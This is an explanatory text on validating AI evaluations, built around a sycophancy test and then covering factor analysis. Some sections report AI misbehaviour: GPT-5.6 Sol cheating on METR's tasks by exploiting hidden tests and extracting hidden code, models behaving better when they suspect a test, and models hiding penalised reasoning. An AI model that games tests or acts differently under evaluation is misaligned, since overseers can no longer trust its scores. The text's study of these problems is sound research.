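Response-process evidence is evidence about how answers come about. The company can get some of it by writing each item in three versions. In the first, the user asks the medical question neutrally. In the second, she states the false belief as her own, and in the third, she mentions that a neighbour holds it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant fails 14 of the 40 items when the belief is the user's own. It also gets five of those 14 wrong when the question is neutral, so ignorance could explain them. Of the other nine, it fails three when the belief is the neighbour's, which suggests that it repeats claims in the prompt, whoever makes them. On the remaining six items, or 15% of the 40, it seems to fail because the user holds the belief. The staff should run each version several times, since some replies will change by chance.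 They also can't rule out sycophancy on the five items the assistant gets wrong anyway, because it may have failed them for both reasons.

Reading transcripts can add to this. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that antibiotics don't cure colds and then agrees with a user who says they do, its error was not due to ignorance. It is harder to interpret reasoning that doesn't mention the fact, because written reasoning may leave out what drove the answer. The reasoning is even less trustworthy if developers penalise a model for what it writes there, since the model may learn to omit whatever is penalised.

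### Memorised answers and changed wording

A model may recognise an item instead of responding to it. Lin lists this as a threat to the content of a test, whether the model has seen an exact copy, a close paraphrase or a similar format. Items from the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, appear word for word in text collected from the web, so a model's answers may reflect remembered associations. OpenAI suspected GPT-5.2 of similar recall on SWE-bench Verified. The health company's items are at risk even if nobody has published them, because people have debunked the myth about antibiotics and colds so often that an assistant may correct it by rote and still give way on a less famous myth.

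Fresh parallel items are the usual diagnostic. The staff write new items for the same cells of the blueprint, keep them private, and compare the two sets. Suppose the assistant fails 35% of the old 40 and 50% of 40 fresh ones (invented numbers). The standard error of that difference is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 40 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 40) = 0.109

or about 11 percentage points, so a gap of 15 could easily be chance. The company would need about 82 items in each set before a gap of that size reached the usual threshold for significance. Even a clear gap might only mean that the fresh items are harder. To check, the staff can give both sets to a model whose training ended before the old items existed. If that model also does worse on the fresh items, the difference probably lies in the items.

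The wording of a prompt can also affect the score. Besides relabelling the options in their moral dilemmas, Oh and Demberg replaced "Respond with one word only." with "Can you respond with one word only?", and Lin reports that this also altered the models' judgments. A moral preference seems unlikely to depend on how the request for a one-word answer is phrased.

The company can write five wordings of each of its 40 beliefs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant gives way on all five wordings for 8 beliefs, on none for 20, and on half the wordings, on average, for the other 12. The overall failure rate is then (8 × 5 + 12 × 2.5) / 200, or 35%. Testing one wording of each belief would have given roughly the same rate, but would not have shown that nearly half the failures depend on phrasing or luck. Repeating each wording separates phrasing from luck, because if phrasing matters,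 the assistant will fail much more consistently on some wordings of a belief than on others.

The rest of the set-up can matter as much as the wording. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced an Anthropic tool that generates evaluations automatically, and used it to rank four Claude models by how much they favour themselves when asked to be neutral judges. They then varied the set-up and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. The last figure is compatible with chance (p = 0.21). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out as the least biased under nearly every setting, so that finding looks fairly safe, but the order of the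 other three depends on the test's configuration.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being evaluated. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI trained models not to break rules covertly. Afterwards the models broke rules covertly less often, but they were also more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. This awareness seemed to account for part of the improvement.

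The effect on a score can be large. If a share *a* of the replies comes from an assistant that has recognised the test, the failure rate is

score = a × (failure rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when unaware)

Suppose the health assistant gives way on 10% of items when it recognises a test and on 40% when it doesn't. With awareness on 30% of the items, it scores 31%. If the next version recognises 80% of them, the score drops to 16% and the assistant passes the company's 20% rule, although it treats unsuspecting users exactly as before. (The numbers are invented.)

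Gupta and colleagues had a judge model look for spontaneous signs of awareness of being tested across four evaluations of 16 models. Such signs recurred only in Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. They also filtered 150 conversations that tested Sonnet 4.5 for self-preference, removing those with high scores for awareness, lack of realism or invalidity as a test. The rate of biased behaviour rose slightly in the remaining conversations. This could mean that suspicion makes a model behave better, or that clumsy scenarios both arouse suspicion and fail to elicit the bias. The filtering doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

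A better method would be an experiment with the same 40 beliefs. The staff could rewrite a random half of the prompts to look like real messages, with typing errors and irrelevant details, leave the rest neat, and then swap the halves. If the assistant gives way more often in the messy version and mentions tests less, awareness of being tested is a likely cause, though the details might also have distracted it. Searching transcripts for words like "evaluation" takes less work, but it finds only the suspicions that a model writes down.

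### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also raise its score by attacking the scoring. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, encountered this in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

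METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, and the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

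| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An example with invented numbers shows how one set of attempts can give such different results. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the way cheating is scored on a few long tasks can change it greatly. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row extends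 to more than five years of full-time work.

Whether 11.3 hours is the right answer depends on the construct. If the construct is the ability and readiness to complete tasks within the rules, METR's usual rule of scoring cheating as failure follows from the definition. But people mostly read time horizons as measures of ability. A model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, and scoring that attempt as a failure understates what it can do. Scoring it as a success credits the model with programming skill when it may only have found a flaw in the test. Leaving the attempt out assumes the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

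On the causal theory, GPT-5.6 Sol's score has at least two causes, skill at the tasks and willingness to cheat, and recounting the same attempts can't separate them. METR could rerun the tasks after fixing the flaws that allow cheating, or tell the model more explicitly what is off limits. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions influence how often models cheat. The cheating rate is therefore also a score that may have several causes, which makes it harder to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is more dishonest than its predecessors.

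METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and based its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It judged the model's skill at software and research tasks to be not significantly beyond the state of the art, and did not think the model could fully automate AI research. This fits the evidence view, in which other evidence can support a decision that one flawed score could not. Transformer likewise points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

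However, some of that evidence came from OpenAI. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, since a developer that detects and reports cheating would probably also detect something worse. It also credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. It had already observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. The health company faces a milder version of this. If it trains the assistant against its judge model and the score falls to 5%, the assistant may have stopped giving way, or it may have learned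 which phrases the judge accepts as a correction. The staff should have a different judge score the replies and read a sample of the passes themselves.

### Checking a score against an established hypothesis

The company could also try nomological validation, as Elkins did with the democratic peace hypothesis, by checking whether its score fits the predictions of a well-supported causal hypothesis. Adcock and Collier regard any interpretation of a score as a falsifiable claim, and nomological validation is one of the more demanding ways to test it.

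Suppose the company has good reason to believe that training assistants on users' approval ratings makes them more sycophantic. It obtains versions of eight assistants from before and after such training and scores them. In this invented example, the score rises for seven of the eight, as the hypothesis predicts. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, seven or more scores would rise only 3.5% of the time.

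That is weak evidence if a rival explanation predicts the same thing. Training on ratings may also make replies warmer, and a judge model that counts warmth as agreement would produce the same seven rises. The staff need a test for which the two explanations predict different results. For instance, if the assistants also reply more warmly to users whose beliefs are true, the staff can have a person check whether the judge starts to label those replies "agreement with a false belief" as well, which would show that it is responding to tone.

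Adcock and Collier recommend nomological validation mainly for measures that have already passed other checks. If content or convergent validation has raised doubts about a measure, analysts probably don't need this further test.

This reasoning can be circular. The company assumes that training on ratings causes sycophancy in order to show that its score measures sycophancy, but it may believe the assumption only because of scores like this one. Adcock and Collier's rule that researchers must not afterwards use the measure to test the same hypothesis solves part of the problem. To avoid circularity, the hypothesis also needs support from a different kind of evidence, such as the judgments of clinicians who read conversations without knowing how the assistants were trained. Similarly, someone can check a new thermometer in boiling water, as long as she doesn't then cite its reading as proof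 that water boils at 100 °C.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that a failed prediction is ambiguous, but the more independent support the hypothesis has, the more reasonable it is to blame the measure.

### Changing the property on purpose

A company with access to a model's training can make versions that are more or less sycophantic and check whether their scores differ accordingly. This is close to a direct test of the causal theory's second condition, that differences in the property cause differences in the score. Psychologists can make a person nervous for an afternoon, but they can't raise copies of the same person with different temperaments.

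The design needs versions that differ in other ways as well, because a score that rises with everything measures nothing in particular. Suppose the health company expands its evaluation to 200 different beliefs and makes four altered versions of its assistant. (Everything in the table is invented.)

| Version of the assistant | Score if the items measure only sycophancy | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
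| Unaltered | (baseline) | 35% |
| Trained to give way to users' beliefs | Higher | 62% |
| Trained to correct users' beliefs | Lower | 12% |
| Trained to get medical facts wrong | Unchanged | 51% |
| Trained to write more warmly | Unchanged | 36% |

The score rises and falls with sycophancy and doesn't change with warmth, which is good evidence that it measures sycophancy. But it also rises by 16 points when the assistant loses its medical knowledge, so the company can't attribute a difference between two assistants to sycophancy unless it knows that they are about equally well informed. The neutral versions of the items would help establish that.

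Training on the evaluation's items, or on anything close to them, would change the scores directly, so the training has to exclude them. The staff could train the assistant to give way about law and cookery and then test it on health. If the health score rises, they have also learned that the tendency carries over between topics, which is some evidence that a single property exists. If it doesn't rise, the training may have taught only a narrow habit.

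Even if models deliberately trained to differ in sycophancy score exactly as expected, the result shows only that sycophancy can affect the score. Two commercial assistants may still score differently for another reason. Such training also tends to produce an obvious version of a property, so an evaluation that detects flagrant flattery may miss the tactful kind that real assistants are more likely to show.

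### How Anthropic checked Bloom

This kind of check is more urgent when a tool writes the whole evaluation, because people might not have looked closely at the items. With Anthropic's Bloom, a researcher describes a behaviour, and AI agents devise scenarios, simulate the user and any software tools, and score each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues say they needed a few days to conceive, refine and generate evaluations of four behaviours, including "delusional sycophancy", in which a model validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs.

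To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues made ten altered models, each with a different quirk, such as flattery, deferring to users or defending inanimate objects. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its normal counterpart, and repeated the exercise three times. The agents that conducted and scored the conversations couldn't see the instructions that created the quirk. Bloom separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. When they read those transcripts, they found that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

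This is encouraging, but it is an easier test than the one in the table above. Gupta and colleagues created the quirks with written instructions rather than by training, and a model instructed to flatter people may do so more uniformly than one that learned to in training. They also used the same description of each behaviour to instruct the altered model and to tell Bloom what to test for. If a description left out some subtle form of flattery, the altered model wouldn't show it, Bloom wouldn't test for it, and the two would still agree. None of the comparisons tests whether Bloom's flattery score would change for a model that was merely warm or ill-informed.

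The result also depended on which model played the user. One quirk made the altered model increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the user, the average scores of the altered and normal models differed by about 1 point, compared with about 6 points with the other models that Gupta and colleagues tried. A team that tested only with GPT-5 might have concluded that the evaluation didn't work or that the quirk wasn't there.

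Bloom's written summaries need a comparison with a normal model even more than its numbers do. In the flattery test, the summary for the normal model described "significant flattery tendencies", and the one for the altered model described "systematic flattery behavior". Someone who read only the first would probably have assumed it was about the altered model.

Gupta and colleagues also compared Bloom's scoring with human judgement. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had several judge models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus and the human labels agreed most at the two ends of the scale, which matters most for a result based on a threshold. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error in the few cases where one score was low and the other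 high.

With 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Gupta and colleagues chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which makes the correlation higher than it would be in an ordinary sample, where most conversations might score 1 or 2. They had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the errors of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which they acknowledge probably helped those two models. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so if the health company used Bloom to measure sycophancy, it would have to label a few dozen sycophancy transcripts of its own, preferably with clinicians who had not written the description of the behaviour.

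## When does factor analysis of items test anything?

If a single tendency makes assistants give way to users, those that give way on one false belief should tend to give way on the others. Factor analysis turns this expectation into a numerical prediction by explaining the correlations among items with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. The prediction can fail to match the observed correlations. But the result means little unless several conditions hold, and statistical software reports factors even when those conditions aren't met.

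### One factor, worked by hand

In the simplest version, one factor lies behind every item:

x_j = λ_j η + ε_j

Here x_j is the score on item j, η is the factor (for the health company, the tendency to give way), and λ_j is the item's loading. The error ε_j covers everything else that affects the item, such as its wording. Suppose the items and the factor all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the errors have nothing to do with the factor or with each other. Two items then have only the factor in common, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

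r_jk = λ_j λ_k

Three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. An analyst sees only the correlations, but she can work backwards:

λ_1² = (r_12 × r_13) / r_23 = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

So the first loading is 0.8, and dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by it gives 0.7 and 0.6.

This calculation doesn't test anything, because it would have worked with almost any three positive correlations. If the last correlation had been 0.50 instead of 0.42, the loadings would have been 0.73, 0.76 and 0.65, and the fit would again have been perfect. With three items, there are three correlations and three loadings to estimate from them, so no correlation is left to check the model against. The calculation can fail only by giving an impossible answer, such as a loading above 1.

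A fourth item adds one loading but three correlations. If its loading is 0.5, it should correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. With one factor, the six correlations must satisfy

r_12 × r_34 = r_13 × r_24 = r_14 × r_23

and these do, since 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Now suppose the third and fourth items actually correlate at 0.60, perhaps because both are about vaccines. The first product doubles to 0.336, and no set of four loadings reproduces all six correlations. With 40 items there are 780 correlations and only 40 loadings, so one factor could fail in a great many ways.

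### Exploring, confirming and summarising

In exploratory factor analysis, the software estimates a loading for every item on every factor, and the analyst decides how many factors to keep. She doesn't specify beforehand which items belong together. In confirmatory factor analysis, she might first specify that all 40 items load on one factor, or that each of the four topics in the blueprint has its own, and then check how well the correlations between items fit that structure. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses confirmatory analysis to compare rival theories of how AI capabilities relate to each other. An exploratory analysis can suggest a theory, but testing it takes new data.

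Researchers often use principal component analysis for the same purpose. But as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains, a principal component captures as much of the total variance as possible, including noise specific to one measure, while a common factor accounts only for what the measures share. For the three items above, the factor accounts for (0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36) / 3, or 50% of the variance, but the first principal component accounts for 66%. Even with three completely unrelated items, the first component accounts for a third. The 70.8% that Ren and colleagues reported for their capability component is also a principal component's share of total variance. It shows that the component summarises the benchmarks well, but it does not test whether one ability produced the scores.

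### How many factors?

Analysts usually choose the number of factors by looking at eigenvalues. An eigenvalue measures how much variance a component accounts for, and a value of 3 means the component accounts for as much variance as three items. The old Kaiser rule keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1. In a small sample, though, chance correlations between unrelated items push eigenvalues above 1.

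Parallel analysis accounts for this. The analyst generates many sets of random data with the same number of cases and items, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of those in the same position in the random data. In *One Capability or Many?*, the threshold for a second factor was 1.57. A second factor with an eigenvalue of 1.3 would have passed Kaiser's rule, even though random data could easily have produced one that large.

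The criteria for how many factors to keep often disagree. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight measures of ability, and one form of parallel analysis keeps three factors while another keeps two. The paper treats "at least two" as the firm conclusion. In *One Capability or Many?*, parallel analysis keeps one factor, but a criterion based on statistical likelihood selects four, because it adds any factor that improves the fit, however little variance it explains.

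A factor can also easily be larger than random data would produce when all the items are related. *semanticfa* (2026) describes software that factor-analyses the wording of questionnaire items, using language models' numerical representations of the text. Real sentences nearly always resemble each other more than random numbers do, so the paper considers parallel analysis a weak test there. Scores from AI models can have the same problem, because general capability can give 40 items about almost anything a first factor larger than random data would produce.

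### Fit indices and their cut-offs

After fitting a confirmatory model, the analyst needs to judge how far its predicted correlations are from the observed ones. This usually starts with the chi-square statistic (χ²), which grows with the mismatch and with the sample size. If the model is right, χ² should roughly equal the degrees of freedom (df), which is the number of correlations minus the number of estimated parameters, such as loadings.

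Two indices build on it. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the excess mismatch per degree of freedom, adjusted for the number of cases N:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

The comparative fit index (CFI) compares that excess with the excess for a baseline model in which no items are related at all:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline)

In an invented example, 201 assistants answer ten items. A one-factor model has 45 − 10 = 35 degrees of freedom and a χ² of 50, so its RMSEA is √(15 / 7,000), or 0.046. If the baseline model has a χ² of 335 with 45 degrees of freedom, the CFI is 1 − 15/290, or 0.948. The usual cut-offs are an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95, so the model passes on RMSEA and just misses on CFI. If the items were more strongly correlated and the baseline χ² were 1,545, the same model χ² of 50 would give a CFI of 0.99.

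These cut-offs come from an article by Hu and Bentler with more than 95,000 citations. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, point out that the article relied on a narrow set of simulations. Hu and Bentler simulated data with three factors and five items for each, and their deliberately wrong models left out either a link between an item and a second factor or correlations between factors. Analysts routinely apply the same cut-offs to one-factor models, which can't contain either mistake.

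The fit indices also respond to things other than mistakes in the model. According to the earlier simulations that Groskurth and colleagues review, a correct model tested on 100 cases appears to fit worse as the analyst adds items of similar quality. A wrong model appears to fit worse by RMSEA when the loadings are high, so a team can be penalised for writing good items. Estimation methods designed for ordered categories generally make the fit look better.

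Fixed cut-offs are appealing because fit indices are hard to interpret in isolation and researchers want a yes or a no, as *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* notes. Groskurth and colleagues would keep the yes or no but tailor the cut-off to each study. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* describes one version, in which the analyst derives a cut-off from simulations based on her own model and data. Somebody still has to decide how serious a mistake must be before the model should fail, and Groskurth and colleagues admit that this is arbitrary. Using the indices to compare rival models is less problematic. The health company would learn less from finding that one factor has a CFI of 0.94 than from finding that four topic factors fit much better than one.

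### Effects or ingredients

In the equation for one factor, the construct produces the item scores. Items of this type are reflective. If an assistant becomes more inclined to give way, it should do so more often about vitamins and about chest pain. Formative items work the other way round, because together they make up the construct:

η = γ_1 x_1 + γ_2 x_2 + … + ζ

The weights γ show how much each item contributes, and ζ stands for unmeasured causes. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, distinguishes this model from a composite, such as a weighted average, whose items and weights fully determine its value.

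Suppose the company also wants an overall safety score that combines how well the assistant corrects false beliefs, sends emergencies to hospital, protects medical records and refuses to prescribe. These behaviours make up safety rather than result from it. An assistant that learns to protect records becomes safer, but it doesn't get any better at recognising a heart attack. A lack of correlation between the four parts is therefore not a fault in the score. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox used this distinction in 1991 to challenge the standard advice that the items of a good measure should be internally consistent.

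Formative measurement has difficulties too. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls it "measurement by fiat", because an analyst or other authority decrees what the construct consists of, as an accrediting body does for a profession. Some methodologists reject formative indicators altogether. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) replies to these critics and calls itself "a minority report". Both sides can agree that it would be a mistake to run a factor analysis on the company's safety score.

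The 40 sycophancy items are harder to classify. They are reflective if the company treats sycophancy as a disposition that produces the failures, but they needn't be if it only wants to estimate how often the assistant leaves users with false beliefs.

Good fit isn't enough to show that a common factor explains the correlations between items. Kruasom notes that a shared method of measurement, or direct effects of some items on others, can produce much the same correlations. Training an assistant to give way about law and cookery, then testing whether it also gives way about health, would be better evidence of a common factor.

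### Twelve assistants and 40 items

If the company decides that its items are reflective and runs all 40 on 12 assistants, each item has 12 scores. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each item's mean from its scores. The 12 differences must add up to zero, so any 11 of them determine the last. The 40 items therefore can't contain more than 11 independent patterns, which means their 40 × 40 correlation matrix has a rank of at most 11.

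When a correlation matrix for 40 items is computed from 12 observations, at least 29 of its 40 eigenvalues are zero. The eigenvalues always add up to the number of items, so the other 11 average at least 40/11, or about 3.6, even if the items are unrelated. Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, would therefore keep many factors even when the data are pure noise. The standard method of confirmatory factor analysis requires inverting the matrix, which is impossible when any eigenvalue is zero.

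Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, had this problem with 29 models and 428 items from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They couldn't run a confirmatory analysis, so they chose four statistics that don't require inverting the matrix and simulated thousands of data sets of the same size to learn how each behaves. One measures how much of the pattern in the answers the subject labels explain. It should ideally be zero when a single ability lies behind all the answers, but it averaged 0.031 in data simulated that way, so they counted only values above 0.042 as evidence of separate abilities. They also simulated models with separate abilities to see how often each statistic would detect them. A team with few models can do the same, and can avoid a misleading result if the simulations show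 that its analysis would usually miss a real difference.

Analysing fewer items at a time is not enough, because the health company would still have only 12 assistants and each correlation would be as uncertain as before. *AI Cartography* draws random subsets of items, and smaller subsets do give smaller matrices, but its purpose is to keep the findings from depending on a particular selection.

A factor analysis needs fewer assistants when loadings are strong and each factor has several items, so no single minimum suits every analysis. Finding the same factors in different data is more convincing than meeting a rule of thumb for sample size. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* checked whether its factors still appeared when it left out each developer's models in turn, which is a sensible test when several models come from the same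 company.

### Items that hardly vary, and items too alike

An item that every model passes or every model fails has no variance, so its correlation with anything is undefined. Sharma and colleagues had to drop 85 of their original 513 items because all 29 models got them wrong. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the hardest sixth of the original set.

Items with very little variation can be more misleading than items with none. Suppose 11 of the 12 assistants pass all ten items in a group, and one poor assistant fails all ten. Every pair of these items then correlates at exactly 1. Factor analysis will return a single factor that explains all the variance in the items, although it only separates the poor assistant from the other 11.

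Training can also reduce the variation. Lin describes a "factorial collapse" in which models trained to be agreeable endorse almost every desirable statement, so the items correlate more strongly and separate traits merge into one general factor. The stronger correlations also inflate Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of internal consistency, so the questionnaire appears to have improved.

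The one-factor equation also assumes that the errors of different items are unrelated. If the company has two items about antibiotics, an assistant that knows little about them will fail both, whatever its general tendency toward sycophancy. Five wordings of one belief, or several items in which an angry user pushes back, will also have related errors. The extra correlation may produce a small separate factor, or it may make those items look central to sycophancy.

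An analyst can allow pairs of errors to correlate, but she should choose the pairs before seeing the results, for instance because two items concern the same belief. If she adds correlations wherever the fit is poor, the fit will improve, but partly because she has adapted the model to chance patterns in the sample.

### Scores of pass or fail

The usual correlation coefficient is a poor fit for items scored 1 or 0. Suppose assistants pass an easy item 90% of the time and a harder one 50% of the time. The closest possible relation is that every assistant that passes the hard item also passes the easy one, so that half of them pass both. The covariance is then 0.50 − 0.90 × 0.50, or 0.05. The standard deviations are √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 and √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the correlation is

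0.05 / (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.33

These items can't correlate above 0.33, even if one ability completely determines both, whereas two items with 50% pass rates can reach 1. Easy items therefore tend to correlate with each other, as do hard items, and an analyst may mistake two levels of difficulty for two abilities.

One remedy is the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that a continuous, normally distributed tendency lies behind each item, and that an assistant passes when the tendency exceeds a threshold. It estimates how strongly these tendencies correlate. The estimate becomes unstable when few assistants fall into one of the four combinations of pass and fail on two items, which will happen very often with only 12 assistants. A set of tetrachoric correlations can also be mutually inconsistent, meaning that no real data could have all of them at once. Sharma and colleagues ran into this problem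 too.

The alternative is an item response model, which predicts the chance of a pass directly. The version that Sharma and colleagues used has two numbers for each item:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j (θ − b_j)))

θ is the assistant's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong assistants from weak ones. If b is 0 and a is 1.5, an assistant with an ability of 1 passes 82% of the time and one with −1 passes 18% of the time. If a is only 0.3, the figures are 57% and 43%, and the item hardly distinguishes them. Discrimination plays the part of a loading, and Sharma and colleagues convert one into the other with the approximation λ = a / √(1 + a²).

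Because difficulty has its own parameter, easy and hard items no longer look like different abilities. The method still needs many models. With only 29, 14% to 26% of the items had an estimated discrimination above 5, depending on where the calculation started, because they separated stronger from weaker models almost perfectly. Sharma and colleagues capped those values at 5.

### What each row stands for

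Running one assistant 1,000 times produces as many spreadsheet rows as running 1,000 assistants once each, but it is still a sample of one assistant.

An invented example shows the trouble. On every item, assistant A gives way 20% of the time and assistant B 60% of the time, and the company runs each of them 500 times in fresh conversations. For assistant A alone, giving way on one item in a run is unrelated to giving way on another, because each reply is a separate draw with the same 20% chance. All its items correlate at about zero, and so do B's. But when the staff put the 1,000 rows together, every pair of items correlates at

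0.04 / 0.24 = 0.17

where 0.04 is the variance between the two assistants' rates and 0.24 is the total variance of an item. One factor with loadings of about 0.41 fits these data beautifully, and with 1,000 rows the result looks highly significant. Yet all of it comes from a single difference between two assistants. The factor could be sycophancy, or medical knowledge, or anything else on which A and B differ.

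Somebody who analysed only assistant A's 500 runs could just as easily make the opposite mistake. They would find no factor and might conclude that the items have nothing in common. The items may still all depend on one tendency, but factors explain variation, so a tendency that stayed constant across the runs wouldn't show up as one.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to identify the smallest unit that they sampled or manipulated independently. This is the model in a comparison of models, the prompt condition in a study of how one model responds to different prompts, and the run or session in a study of repeated runs. If a model answers 40 prompts in one session, the 40 answers form one group, as would one person's responses to 40 sentences. Multilevel statistical models can separate the levels by treating responses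 as nested within language models.

In the study of 25 models, each model answered every item 30 times, and the main analysis used half of these runs. To keep the repeated runs from making the sample look larger than it was, the study weighted each run by 1/15, so that each model counted once and the effective sample was 25. For the same reason, it also repeated the analysis on the models' averages alone.

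Variation within one assistant can be worth analysing for its own sake. The company could run its assistant under 300 different sets of instructions, some asking for warmth and others for brevity or caution. If item scores rise and fall together across these sets, a factor describes how instructions change that assistant's behaviour, but not necessarily how assistants from different developers differ. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* raises the same issue about human intelligence. Factors in that field summarise differences between people, while theories of intelligence usually concern processes within a person, so inferring one from the other needs testing.

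### Nonsense that passed

Even when the data suit the method, good results may not show that the items measure anything. In 2017 the psychometrician Andrew Maul gave people questionnaires he had designed to be meaningless and ran the standard checks on their answers. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes his three studies.

For the first, Maul took an eight-item questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the invented word "gavagai". Four hundred people rated their agreement with statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". Two correlated factors explained 99% of the items' shared variance, and alpha was 0.91. The scores correlated at 0.41 with the original questionnaire about intelligence, and at 0.09 with both agreeableness and openness.

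Those sentences still had some meaning, because people could respond to the idea of changing. In the second study, Maul used scrambled Latin filler text, and in the third he left out the statements, so each item was only a number. The first factor explained 92% of the shared variance for the Latin and 98% for the blanks, with an alpha of 0.96 for both. Maul concluded that researchers should expect such results from survey data by default and shouldn't count them as positive evidence of validity. He claimed only that researchers can't rely on these checks to expose a bad questionnaire, not that the checks never do.

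Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, gave a different account of what had gone wrong. They doubted that the gavagai items measured nothing, since each person may have filled in a meaning and stuck to it. They also noted that the items were practically interchangeable. Any set of near-identical questions will look excellent in a factor analysis, however people understand them. The psychologist Raymond Cattell had long before called such a set a "bloated specific". Rhemtulla and colleagues would have been much more worried if questions with really different content had done as well. In their view, factor analysis assumes that the items target some attribute and was never meant to show when that assumption is false.

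Arias et al. tested these explanations on new samples. They repeated the gavagai study with 610 people and asked what the word had meant to them, and 81.3% had given it a meaning. The gavagai scores correlated with the real questionnaire at 0.94 among people who took the word to mean intelligence, but at 0.21 among those who gave it no meaning, for whom alpha also fell to 0.55. So the gavagai items in the first study had partly measured something.

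The second study by Arias et al. supports Maul more strongly. They asked 548 people how well seven made-up adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. A one-factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, with a CFI of 0.99 and an RMSEA of 0.019. For seven real adjectives describing extraversion, the CFI was 0.85 and the RMSEA was 0.145. A researcher who relied on the cut-offs would have kept the made-up scale and rejected the extraversion scale. Arias et al. raised the CFI for extraversion to 0.96 by letting related adjectives, such as "extraverted" and "talkative", share some error, but only after seeing the misfit.

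Arias et al. could distinguish the made-up adjectives from the real ones by comparing the single factor with a model that sorted people into three unordered groups. The three-group model fitted the made-up adjectives much better. About half of the people had scattered their answers, 41% had mostly chosen the lowest category, and 8% had chosen the middle. For the real adjectives, the single factor fitted better. A third set of items, meaningful but deliberately unrelated, produced no factor, so factor analysis doesn't find structure in everything.

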